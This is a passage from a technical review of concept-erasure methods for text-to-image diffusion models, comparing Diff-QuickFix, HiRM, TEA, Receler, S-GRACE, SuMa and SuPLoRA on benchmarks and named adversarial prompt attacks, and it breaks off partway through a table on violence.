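Basu and colleagues repeated the restored run for each layer of the denoiser, copying the clean output at every denoising step. They did the same in the text encoder, restoring one layer at one token position at a time. The encoder has 12 blocks, each consisting of a self-attention layer, in which tokens exchange information, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

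They measured the effect of restoring a layer $a$ with the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption $c$:

$$\text{effect}(a)=\left|\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}(a)},c)-\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\right|.$$

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so the first term alone is enough to rank the layers. To set a cut-off score, people judged whether restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute matched the caption. The cut-off was the lowest average score among the layers that passed for all ten prompts.

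The main experiment used 168 captions about objects in various places, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours and 56 about animals doing something. Basu and colleagues left out captions about camera angles and numbers of objects, because the unedited model often got these wrong.

### What the traces found

In the denoiser, many layers could restore a concept, and which ones did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Most cross-attention layers had little effect, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt enters the denoiser through these layers.

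The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, the only place that restored the picture was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("gogh" in "van gogh"). Earlier tracing studies of language models had instead pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

The encoder's causal mask may explain much of this, because the last token of a name is the first position that can access the whole name. Later layers pass the information on to the end-of-text markers. If the program repairs only a late layer at the name's last token, the markers have already taken in the noise. The trace may therefore show where a name enters the encoder, but it isn't evidence that the first layer stores what Van Gogh's paintings look like.

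### The edit

The first self-attention layer has four weight matrices. Three compute the queries, keys and values. Diff-QuickFix changes only the fourth, $W_{\text{out}}$, which turns the weighted average of the values into the layer's output.

The editor writes pairs of captions, one for the target and one for an anchor, such as "Van Gogh" and "painting". For each pair, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches $W_{\text{out}}$ at the target's last token, and $v_i$ is the output that the original matrix $W'_{\text{out}}$ gives for the anchor. The new matrix minimises

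$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_{\text{out}}k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W_{\text{out}}-W'_{\text{out}}\rVert^2.$$

This is the least-squares problem that TIME solves in cross-attention, so the same formula solves it directly. The penalty $\lambda$ is the only protection for other concepts, because Diff-QuickFix has no preservation set. As with TIME, a word whose vector overlaps with the target's therefore moves towards the anchor too.

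The two concepts also remain different inside the encoder after the edit. CLIP adds each layer's output to that layer's input, so the original embedding of "gogh" bypasses the edited layer. The method still works, which suggests that later layers depend mostly on what the first attention layer adds.

Diff-QuickFix needs no images and takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues describe it as 1,000 times faster than ESD and Concept Ablation, but that figure can only be rough because reported training times for those two methods differ about twelvefold.

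### The authors' tests

Basu and colleagues removed five styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dalí, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects or characters (cat, Grumpy Cat, Nemo, Snoopy and R2D2). They measured success by the CLIP score between the new pictures and the name of the removed concept, where lower is better. Diff-QuickFix did about as well as ESD and Concept Ablation. It could also remove all ten concepts in one edit with similar scores. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the average score from 0.29 to 0.21.

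Diff-QuickFix can also update facts, which neither ESD nor Concept Ablation was designed to do. Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump for "President of the United States", and the edit redirected the phrase to Joe Biden, who was president at the time. The score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the correct answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

These figures help interpret the test with 50 artists. Before the edit, pictures that didn't show the correct person still scored 0.22 for his name, so 0.21 is roughly what an absent subject would get. But a damaged picture could also score low, and Basu and colleagues didn't use a classifier or human ratings to tell the two cases apart.

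To check locality, they edited one concept at a time and tested the other nine. The scores hardly changed, even for Monet after they removed Van Gogh. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) later reported a small loss on 320 everyday prompts. The CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell from 30.04 to 29.61 after style edits and to 29.32 after object edits.

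The edit also withstood some rewording of prompts. After it removed Van Gogh's style, "van gog" and "Dutch artist with one ear" mostly failed to bring the style back, but "Starry night painting" succeeded, as it had with Concept Ablation. When Basu and colleagues redirected the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in images for prompts about the scenery of Paris. They expected more caption pairs to fix such cases, but an editor would have to think of each case in advance.

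### From restoring a layer to editing it

Basu and colleagues reason that if restoring a layer brings a concept back, editing that layer should remove it. But a successful restoration shows only that a clean signal in that layer is enough to produce the concept. Editing the layer removes the concept only if the model can't produce it without that layer. If several layers can each bring the concept back, editing one of them may have no effect.

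The Diff-QuickFix paper applied the same edit to each of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers in turn. Only the edit to the first layer lowered the CLIP score for the target, while edits to the other eleven left the pictures much as before. This is good evidence that the first layer is the right place for this edit. It doesn't rule out that a different edit could work in a later layer, since every attempt used the same formula and token.

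The denoiser is a counterexample to the general rule. Tracing found most cross-attention layers unimportant, yet ESD-x and UCE remove concepts by changing exactly those layers. The 2024 follow-up by Basu and colleagues helps explain this with a different test, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest instead of repairing a corrupted run. For example, most layers might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while two receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears, those two layers were needed to produce it.

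In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers were enough to control a style, and another two controlled objects and facts. In SD-XL, a larger model with 70 such layers, three controlled styles and five controlled objects. So a layer can be necessary for a concept even if it can't restore the concept alone, and removal depends on whether the layer is necessary.

The reported success rate of 92.58% overstates how complete the control is. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, and every rating above 1 counted as a success. For styles, only 37.5% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

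The follow-up then applied the closed-form edit to just these layers, a method called LocoEdit. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, LocoEdit did about as well as Diff-QuickFix on styles, better on facts and slightly worse on objects.

It also showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the single causal place in its text encoder, but SD-XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, do not. T5 has no causal mask, so tokens after the subject can share information with it in both directions. When Basu and colleagues tried LocoEdit on DeepFloyd, mapping only the subject's last token to a new target produced meaningless pictures. They suspect that mapping all the tokens would destroy too much other information.

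### What an edit before the denoiser changes

An edited encoder affects every text that passes through it. The same file can therefore work with versions of the model in which a user has fine-tuned the denoiser, but the edit can also have unwanted effects. If the encoder turns "nudity" into something harmless, a user who types "nudity" as a negative prompt would no longer steer the model away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion would lose part of its protection in the same way.

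The edit leaves the denoiser unchanged. In one of their tracing experiments, Basu and colleagues restored a single denoiser layer and replaced the whole prompt with noise in every later cross-attention layer. The model still generated the right object. Once the denoiser's internal features represent a concept, it can finish the image without further input from the prompt.

Basu and colleagues acknowledge that an optimised prompt could therefore still reach the concept, and that someone with the weights could train the encoder to recognise it again. Undoing the edit is even easier in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its encoder is the public version of CLIP and a user can replace the edited file with the original. The argument that editing weights leaves no separate component to switch off applies poorly here.

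### HiRM: changing the first block to reach a goal in the last

Nudity was a harder target than styles. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that Diff-QuickFix removed much of it but visibly harmed everyday pictures. They argue that early layers hold a loose collection of features that many concepts share, and that the meaning of a whole phrase forms only in later layers. Their method, HiRM, therefore separates the place where the weights change from the place where training measures success. It trains only the first block, but its loss depends on what comes out of the last:

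$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-s\,r_t\rVert^2.$$

$h_t$ is the last block's vector for token $t$, $r_t$ is the direction it should take, and $s$ sets the length. HiRM-R chooses $r_t$ at random, while HiRM-S takes it from an anchor, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious anchor, so HiRM-S calculates one. It takes the difference between prompts like "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" and subtracts it from the vectors of a nudity prompt.

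Lee and colleagues tested the central idea by always training the first block with random directions and moving only the goal. The table gives the share of pictures with nudity on a subset of I2P and the CLIP score on everyday captions. For the unedited model, the share is 24.81% and the CLIP score is 31.0.

| Place of the goal | Pictures with nudity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| First block, MLP | 0.75% | 18.72 |
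| Second block, MLP | 0.32% | 18.70 |
| Second block, attention output | 3.65% | 25.76 |
| Last block, MLP | 13.10% | 29.99 |
| Last block, attention output | 2.47% | 30.14 |

Setting the training goal in an early MLP removes almost all nudity but ruins the model. With the goal in the last block's attention output, which HiRM uses, training the same weights removes most of the nudity with little damage to the model. So the damage comes largely from the goal the first block is trained toward, and much less from changing its weights. Depth doesn't fully explain the difference, since a goal in the last block's MLP leaves more than five times as much nudity as one in the same block's attention output.

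Ring-A-Bell is an attack that builds a nudity direction in much the same way as HiRM-S. On its prompts, the unedited model produced nudity about 90% to 96% of the time and HiRM-S at most 1.05%. HiRM-R, which doesn't use the direction, did nearly as well, which suggests that HiRM-S's result isn't mostly due to this similarity. UnlearnDiff, the attack that Gong and colleagues used on RECE, still succeeded 19% of the time against HiRM-S. The CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.315 to 0.306.

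Without further training, Lee and colleagues also moved the encoder trained with HiRM-R to FLUX.1-dev, a newer model with a transformer in place of the U-Net. Success rates on three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 87–88% to 38–44%, and the CLIP score stayed at 0.308. On ordinary I2P prompts, the rate fell only from 4.49% to 3.23%. The success was probably partial because FLUX also reads the prompt through T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged. Diff-QuickFix transferred less well, with success rates of 52–64% on the Ring-A-Bell prompts and almost no change on I2P.

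An encoder edit can also supplement an edit to the denoiser. Adding HiRM-R to ESD on FLUX lowered the attack success rate on one Ring-A-Bell set from 41.05% to 12.63%. But adding it to Concept Ablation raised the success rate of another attack, MMA-Diffusion, from 3.2% to 4.4%.

### TEA: making unsafe prompts look like safe ones

Diff-QuickFix fits its new matrix to one token per caption, whereas TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) trains the text encoder on every word of a prompt. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 prompts containing nudity and five safe counterparts for each. One such pair is "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden".

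Training is adversarial. A small discriminator learns to classify each token's vector as coming from a safe or an unsafe prompt, while the encoder learns to produce vectors for unsafe prompts that the discriminator classifies as safe. A second loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to those the original encoder produces. The procedure takes about five seconds on one graphics card.

Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound. Let $R_c$ be the probability that an unsafe prompt produces the concept and $R_a$ the same probability for a safe one. Then

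$$R_c\leq R_a+\tfrac12 d,$$

where $d$ is twice the largest difference in how often any classifier, from a sufficiently broad class, flags the two kinds of encoded prompt. If the best classifier flagged 60% of unsafe prompts and 50% of safe ones, $d$ would be 0.2. With $R_a$ at 1%, unsafe prompts could then produce the concept at most 11% of the time. In other words, if nothing can distinguish the two kinds of prompt after encoding, the denoiser can't either.

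The bound is correct, but it covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution, and an attacker can choose others. Fooling one small discriminator that takes single tokens as input also doesn't prove that $d$ is small. Farashah and colleagues trained a new classifier on the encoder's internal vectors and found that safe and unsafe prompts had become harder to separate, especially in the final layers. The evidence for TEA's robustness therefore comes from its test results.

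On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA cut the average success rate of three sets of adversarial prompts from 92.58% to 1.14%, while the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72. On the full I2P set, it removed more than 99% of detected body parts. Unlike UCE, it removed male and female nudity about equally well, even though most of its training prompts describe women.

One experiment by Farashah and colleagues is directly relevant to Diff-QuickFix's choice of a single token. They applied the adversarial loss only to the words in each training prompt that express nudity. MMA-Diffusion prompts then succeeded 28.30% of the time, compared with 1.20% when TEA trained on all the words. The restricted version did slightly less harm to everyday pictures, with a CLIP score of 30.88 instead of 30.65. They explain that attention spreads the concept to other words, from which it can still reach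 the denoiser. Other tokens therefore matter too, though the last subject token may be the best single place to edit.

TEA affects neighbouring concepts. When it removed Van Gogh, pictures in other artists' styles changed by an average LPIPS of 0.18, more than three times as much as with UCE, although TEA also changed the Van Gogh pictures more than UCE did, by 0.40. A face recogniser identified erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of their pictures, whether TEA had erased one, five or ten people. It recognised 100 other celebrities in 89.8% of pictures from the original model, 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten.

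For newer models, Farashah and colleagues trained all three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5, including T5. The average success rate of the adversarial prompts fell from 42.79% to 7.49%. They then moved the matching CLIP and T5 encoders to FLUX.1-dev without more training, and the rate there fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Some of the remaining cases were false alarms, in which NudeNet had flagged the shoulders or midriffs of clothed people. Someone who has the weights could still train the concept back in, and Farashah and colleagues, like Basu and colleagues, leave open how to prevent this.

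## Receler: adding a small trained module that removes the concept

Diff-QuickFix and TEA change the prompt vectors before the denoiser receives them. Receler acts later, after cross-attention has turned those vectors into image features. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, keep all the original weights frozen and insert a small network, the eraser, after each cross-attention layer. The eraser computes a correction and adds it to the layer's output. (*AEGIS*, whose first author is also called Huang, comes from a different group.)

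Together, the erasers have roughly 3 million parameters, or 0.37% of the size of the U-Net. The project page by Huang and colleagues gives 3.7%, which is probably a misplaced decimal point.

### The argument from paraphrases

Huang and colleagues object that UCE and Forget-Me-Not only detach particular words from images. After either method erases "car", a prompt for a jeep may still produce one, because the edited layers don't represent a jeep as a kind of car. They also object that ESD and Concept Ablation train so many weights that they damage the model's other abilities.

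The output of cross-attention seems a better place to intervene. Prompts that lead to similar pictures should produce similar features there, even if they share no words. A module that detects car-like features could then remove them whether the user typed "car" or "jeep".

Receler differs less from the word-based methods than this suggests. Editing one phrase also partly affects related phrases, as ESD-x's Eiffel Tower test showed. Receler also leaves the self-attention layers unchanged, which can help form a car even without the word "car".

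### The three losses

The first loss is ESD's, with the same negatively guided target, but only the eraser's parameters change.

The second loss confines the correction to the part of the picture that shows the concept. While the original model processes the concept's name, the program collects the attention maps for its tokens from the middle layers of the U-Net and averages them. It then sets a mask $M$ to 1 wherever the average reaches a threshold and to 0 elsewhere. After enlarging the mask to the size of each layer's features, it computes

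$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert o^l\odot(1-\tilde{M})\rVert^2,$$

where $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$, $\tilde{M}$ is the enlarged mask and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. In a picture of a car outside a house, corrections on the car cost nothing, but any correction on the house adds to the loss. Forget-Me-Not trains the attention map itself, whereas Receler uses it only to locate the concept.

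The regulariser has no preservation set, and it applies only to pictures that the model makes from the target's name. Receler therefore protects other concepts only if an eraser that has learned to leave the house unchanged in pictures of cars also leaves it unchanged when the prompt asks for a house without a car. The mask should help most with objects that have a clear outline. A painter's style covers the whole canvas, so there is much less background to protect.

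The third loss prepares the eraser for prompts that differ from the concept's name. It trains a few extra prompt vectors $a$, appended to the name $c$, to make the model with the eraser, $\epsilon_{\theta'}$, behave like the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,[c;a],t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Training alternates between two steps. The vectors first learn to bring the concept back while the eraser stays fixed. The vectors are then frozen, and the eraser learns to remove whatever they brought back. RECE follows a similar cycle but calculates its vectors from the key and value projections alone, while Receler tests its vectors on the whole denoiser. The learned vectors needn't correspond to real words. They stand in for paraphrases that the editor hasn't thought of, though how well they do so has to be tested.

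### The test with paraphrased prompts

Huang and colleagues used only the class names to erase each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each erased class, they generated 150 images with a simple prompt such as "A photo of airplane" and 150 more with 50 paraphrases written by ChatGPT. One airplane paraphrase describes a black stealth bomber over a desert at dusk. They also generated 50 images for each of the nine other classes. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then checked whether each image contained the class its prompt described.

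This gives three scores: efficacy $E$ (how often the detector still finds the target with simple prompts), robustness $R$ (the same with paraphrases) and locality $L$ (how often it finds the other classes). Low values of $E$ and $R$ are good, and so is a high $L$. The harmonic mean combines them:

$$H=\frac{3}{(1-E)^{-1}+(1-R)^{-1}+L^{-1}}.$$

One bad score pulls $H$ down sharply, so a method can't do well by leaving the model almost unchanged.

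| Method | Target found, simple prompts ($E$) | Target found, paraphrases ($R$) | Other classes found ($L$) | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.1% | 87.9% | 87.9% | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92.9% | 83.1% | 87.4% | 14.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 88.5% | 80.2% | 86.0% | 20.1 |
| ESD | 17.1% | 39.9% | 75.9% | 71.6 |
| UCE | 17.1% | 42.4% | 81.6% | 72.0 |
| Receler | 14.9% | 17.6% | 82.1% | 83.2 |

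Receler's advantage over ESD and UCE is almost entirely on paraphrased prompts, where the other two leave more than twice as many recognisable targets. On simple prompts it is only about two points better than they are, and its locality is practically the same as UCE's.

Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation barely removed anything, though this may reflect the settings more than what the methods can do. Huang and colleagues used the published settings throughout, but Forget-Me-Not needs tuning for each concept. Concept Ablation works best when the target has an obvious broader anchor, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat", and a whole class such as cats has no equally natural anchor.

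Receler did worst on automobiles, the paper's own example. The detector still found them in 46.7% of images from the simple prompt and 62.0% of images from paraphrases. Receler beat ESD (81.3%) and UCE (79.3%) on paraphrases, but it was far from removing cars under every name. The detector may have accepted some vans or trucks as automobiles, which would raise the figures for all the methods. Receler did far better on cats, which appeared in 0.7% of the images from paraphrases.

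### How much the location of the edit matters

ESD's results cast some doubt on the argument from paraphrases. ESD trains the denoiser's prediction instead of remapping words, yet it handled paraphrases only slightly better than UCE. Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of Receler separately.

| What they trained | Target found, paraphrases | Other classes found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, erasing loss only | 39.4% | 75.2% |
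| Eraser, erasing loss only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Eraser with regulariser | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Eraser with learned prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Eraser with both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Moving the edit from the whole model to the eraser improved robustness by 4.5 points, and adding the other two losses improved it by another 17.3. So Receler's robustness comes mostly from how Huang and colleagues train the eraser rather than where they put it.

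The regulariser was meant to protect other concepts, but it also made the erasure more thorough, possibly because its mask makes the eraser change the object instead of lowering its loss by changing the background. Learned prompts alone slightly reduced locality, but adding the regulariser raised it above its original level.

### Unsafe content and everyday pictures

For the I2P benchmark, Huang and colleagues trained one eraser on "nudity" and another on a list of inappropriate concepts. The second reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 48.9% to 27.0%, compared with 31.3% for UCE, 32.8% for ESD and 33.7% for Safe Latent Diffusion. However, UCE did better on sexual prompts (25.5% against 29.4%), and Safe Latent Diffusion did better on hate prompts (22.5% against 28.6%). The nudity eraser reduced the number of detected body parts from 743 to 115, compared with 139 for ESD, 179 for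 UCE and 415 for Forget-Me-Not.

On 30,000 COCO captions, the nudity eraser had the same CLIP score (31.32) and FID (14.27) as the original model, to two decimal places. A module that responds only to nudity could leave everyday pictures almost untouched, but an exact tie on both measures is still surprising. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a CLIP score of 31.02 and an FID of 14.10 for Receler, compared with 31.34 and 14.05 for the original. The damage to everyday pictures is evidently small, though probably not zero.

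Huang and colleagues also tested Receler on prompts from two attack programs, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, which they hadn't used in training. With P4D's prompts, Receler produced nudity in 31.2% of images, compared with 51.9% for UCE, the next best method. With Ring-A-Bell's, the rates were 1.1% for Receler and 49.5% for UCE. Violence was much harder to remove, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts still produced it 59.2% of the time.

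### Better substitutes for the concept during training

If most of Receler's effect comes from training against learned prompts, the quality of those prompts matters a great deal. Yin and colleagues argue that faster versions of this training use poor ones. To judge whether a learned vector represents the concept, a program should average the denoiser's error over many noise levels and noise samples at every step. To save time, the AdvUnlearn method draws one new sample per step, and R.A.C.E. uses the same sample throughout.

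Yin and colleagues measured the effect on three partly erased models. Pictures from vectors fitted with 100 samples had an average CLIP score of 26.22 for the target concept, compared with 24.97 for ten samples and 23.79 for one. An eraser that uses the weaker vectors may therefore never be trained on some of what the model can still generate.

The paper's own method, S-GRACE, uses one sample but penalises vectors whose meaning, according to CLIP's text encoder, drifts too far from the concept's name. This raised the score from 23.79 to 24.73. A second measure, which compares the pictures directly with those from the 100-sample vectors, barely improved (from 0.606 to 0.614). In the finished edit, however, the penalty cut the UnlearnDiff attack's success rate on nudity prompts from 73.94% to 12.68%.

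S-GRACE also changes a different part of the model from Receler. It trains the text encoder $T_\theta$ and keeps a frozen copy $T$ of the original:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}={}&\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big(1+\text{sim}\big(T(c),T_\theta(a_i)\big)+\alpha\big[1-\text{sim}\big(T(a_i),T_\theta(a_i)\big)\big]\Big)\\&+\frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\lVert T(r_j)-T_\theta(r_j)\rVert^2.\end{aligned}$$

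Here "sim" is cosine similarity. The first term pushes each learned vector $a_i$ away from the target's old meaning. The term with $\alpha$ keeps the vector from moving too far, so it ends up at something related. The last term holds fixed a set of prompts $r_j$, suggested by GPT-4, that often occur with the target but don't belong to it. When Yin and colleagues removed either of the last two terms, attacks stopped working altogether, but the model also stopped working, and its CLIP score on everyday captions fell to about 16.

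The full S-GRACE method takes four minutes per concept. Averaged over ordinary prompts and three attacks, it left nudity in 8.8% of images and violence in 22.5%, compared with 25.3% and 66.3% for Receler. Both methods removed Van Gogh's style completely. The stronger nudity edit did more damage to unrelated images, with a CLIP score of 29.44 on everyday captions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to the CCE attack, which uses textual inversion to learn a new token for the concept.

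### A concept as several directions

In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) suggest why CCE is so hard to stop. They learned several tokens for the same concept and used Concept Ablation to erase one of them. The others, which had cosine similarities to it of 0.6 to 1, stopped working too. But the edited model could still produce the concept from a newly learned token whose similarity to the old ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. They conclude that erasure reaches tokens with a similarity above 0.6, although their experiment doesn't show what happens between 0.4 and 0.6.

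On this account, a concept occupies several directions in the space of prompt vectors, and a defence has to cover all of them. They tested this with STEREO, an earlier method that collects such tokens over several rounds and erases them together. CCE still succeeded 85.32% of the time when STEREO erased two tokens, but 3.21% of the time when it erased three.

STEREO pushes the model away from the tokens, much as ESD does. SuMa instead moves them to something close by, which it finds automatically. Early in its training, a token for Grumpy Cat stands for cats in general, so SuMa uses the early versions of the tokens to define a reference subspace. It then trains the key and value projections $W_i$ to move the finished tokens $u_j$ into that subspace:

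$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}}=\sum_{i,j}\lVert W_iu_j-P_iW_iu_j\rVert^2,$$

where $P_i$ projects a vector onto the reference subspace for layer $i$. The loss is zero when the token's output lies entirely within it. A similar term keeps the reference subspace in place, and Concept Ablation's loss trains the noise prediction.

The last of these matters most for the argument from paraphrases. CCE succeeded about half the time when Nguyen and colleagues replaced Concept Ablation with UCE, and between 7% and 18% of the time when they replaced it with ESD. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that remapping words is not enough by itself, though it is better evidence for training on the model's predictions than for editing any particular location in the model.

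| Erased concepts | CCE success, STEREO | FID, STEREO | CCE success, SuMa | FID, SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed and objects | 5% | 27.33 | 12% | 18.33 |
| Celebrities | 2% | 26.33 | 9% | 17.94 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 28.04 | 5% | 17.18 |
| Characters | 3% | 27.04 | 17% | 22.34 |

The original model's FID in this test is 17.04, so SuMa appears to give up a little robustness for much better pictures. However, this test may overstate STEREO's side effects. Nguyen and colleagues used their own reimplementation of STEREO, and Yin and colleagues list an FID of only 16.19 for its Van Gogh edit, up from 14.05. *BARRIER* (2026) gives 15.70 for STEREO's nudity edit, up from 14.13. *BARRIER* does report a similar result for the attack, with CCE succeeding 66.31% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 4.21% against STEREO.

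SuMa is slow because it has to alternate between learning and erasing tokens, and Nguyen and colleagues say it works less well for nudity. They didn't test Receler. Receler's learned vectors always accompany the concept's name, so they may not cover tokens as far from the name as the ones CCE finds.

### Whether a user can remove the eraser

Anyone who has the model's files can remove Receler's eraser. The eraser's output is added to that of the cross-attention layer, and the original weights are unchanged, so deleting the eraser or setting its output to zero restores the original model exactly. This requires no training or special prompt. Receler therefore lacks the main advantage that editing weights has over filters.

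This makes little difference for Stable Diffusion 1.4, since anyone can download the unedited version. It would matter for a new model that its developer released only in edited form. Receler makes more sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users can't access the module. The company could also switch concepts on and off as needed.

Huang and colleagues present that flexibility as an advantage. To erase several concepts, they average the outputs of separately trained erasers, without further training. But averaging weakens each correction. If a picture contains only one of ten erased concepts and the other nine erasers add almost nothing, the relevant correction shrinks to about a tenth of its full strength. The paper supports combining erasers only with sample pictures, which don't show how many concepts the method can handle.

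### Sharing adapters among many concepts

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that separate modules take up more storage with each new concept, and that erasing many celebrities one by one can leave the model unable to draw an ordinary person. To address both problems, their method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group the targets under broader concepts, such as "person" or "bird", and trains one adapter for each group.

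These adapters are low-rank updates to the key and value projections. For group $j$ and an input vector $h$, the output is

$$o=Wh+A_jB_jh.$$

SuPLoRA sets the rows of $B_j$ at right angles to the main directions of the broader concept's vectors, then freezes $B_j$ and trains only $A_j$. For "person", $B_jh$ is then close to zero, so the adapter adds almost nothing, regardless of the values in $A_j$. SPEED protects its listed concepts in much the same way.

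Training lowers the attention to the target's words wherever a segmentation program finds the target, and the model learns to denoise the rest of the picture as usual. Finally, Tu and colleagues fit one set of weights to reproduce the adapters' outputs for the erased concepts and the original model's outputs for general concepts. The finished model has no separate module that a user could remove.

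The test of SuPLoRA erased 30 celebrities, 30 kinds of object and four pornographic concepts together. The model was supposed to remain able to generate another 100 celebrities and 100 kinds of object.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Erased objects recognised | Other celebrities recognised | Other objects recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 34.59 |
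| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 18.51 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 18.36 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 17.92 |

ESD-u removed the targets by ruining the model. SuPLoRA kept more of the other concepts than UCE or MACE while removing about as many targets. SuPLoRA took 18 minutes, and sharing adapters reduced their size from 28.5 to 7.11 megabytes. Tu and colleagues didn't include Receler in the comparison.

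Freezing $B_j$ seems to matter more than choosing it carefully. The CLIP score for the broader concepts was 25.19 with ordinary low-rank adapters, 26.08 with a frozen random $B_j$, and 26.21 with the constructed one. The careful choice helped more with the celebrities that were not erased. Their recognition rate was 79.1% with ordinary adapters, 81.1% with a random $B_j$, and 83.4% with the constructed one. Tu and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the targets have little in common, because they then form few useful groups.

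## Comparisons of the methods on the same tests

In each method's own paper, the people who designed the method chose the prompts, the detector and the settings, and they had more reason to adjust their own method than its rivals. The UCE paper, for example, limited ESD to 1,000 training steps even when it had to erase 100 artists, and the Receler paper didn't tune Forget-Me-Not for each concept. These choices are easy to defend, but they make the rival look worse. None of the five original papers compares all five methods.

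In four later studies, researchers compared several of the methods on the same tests. Two of the groups were also proposing their own method, so their results need some caution too. But they had no stake in how the older methods ranked against one another, which is what matters here.

### All five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The July 2026 paper *AEGIS*, by Huang and colleagues (not the group behind Receler), tests all five methods with their official code and default settings. ESD-u trained for 1,000 steps at $\eta=1$, Receler for 500 steps and Forget-Me-Not for 35.

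The nudity tests used 300 prompts from I2P, 89 visual synonyms (prompts that imply nudity in innocent words), and adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. The first four columns of numbers give the rate of unsafe outputs, and the last two come from 1,000 everyday COCO captions.

| Model | I2P | Visual synonyms | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
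| Unedited | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| ESD-u | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 30.58 | 69.41 |
| UCE | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 28.22 | 110.35 |
| Receler | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 30.13 | 70.10 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 31.23 | 113.33 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 30.37 | 70.09 |

Receler removed the most nudity on three of the four sets, and UCE came second overall. The other three methods hardly changed the I2P rate. With 300 prompts and a rate near 0.4, chance alone could shift a figure by five or six percentage points, which may explain the small differences between these three methods and the unedited model.

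Huang and colleagues take the results on visual synonyms as evidence that edits of this kind miss prompts without the expected words, and the remaining rates are high. But the unedited model's rate is also much higher on these prompts, at 0.98 compared with 0.45 on I2P, so proportional reductions are a fairer comparison. UCE lowered the rate by 60% on I2P and 69% on visual synonyms, Receler by 82% and 80%, and ESD-u by 13% and 18%. None of the five methods did clearly worse on visual synonyms by this measure.

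The results give little reason to think that visual synonyms are a special weakness of these edits, but they don't refute the hypothesis behind the label "trigger-specific". Many I2P prompts don't name nudity either, so the comparison may be between two kinds of implicit prompt. A better test would compare prompts that contain the word "nudity" with prompts that describe the same pictures without using the word.

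UCE and Receler differ more clearly on the adversarial prompts. Receler almost eliminated nudity from the pictures made with Ring-A-Bell prompts, while UCE left it in 68% of them. This fits Receler's training against learned prompts. On MMA-Diffusion, however, Receler did slightly worse than UCE. One possible reason is that the detector's list of unsafe body parts includes male chests. In the counts of individual body parts, Receler cut exposed female breasts from 410 to 66 but increased bare male chests from 157 to 202, while UCE left 283 female breasts and 13 male chests. Some of Receler's failures were therefore probably pictures of shirtless men.

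### Violence, and edits trained on implicit prompts

For violence, Huang and colleagues used a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder. They did not test Forget-Me-Not on this concept.

| Model | I2P | Visual synonyms | Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
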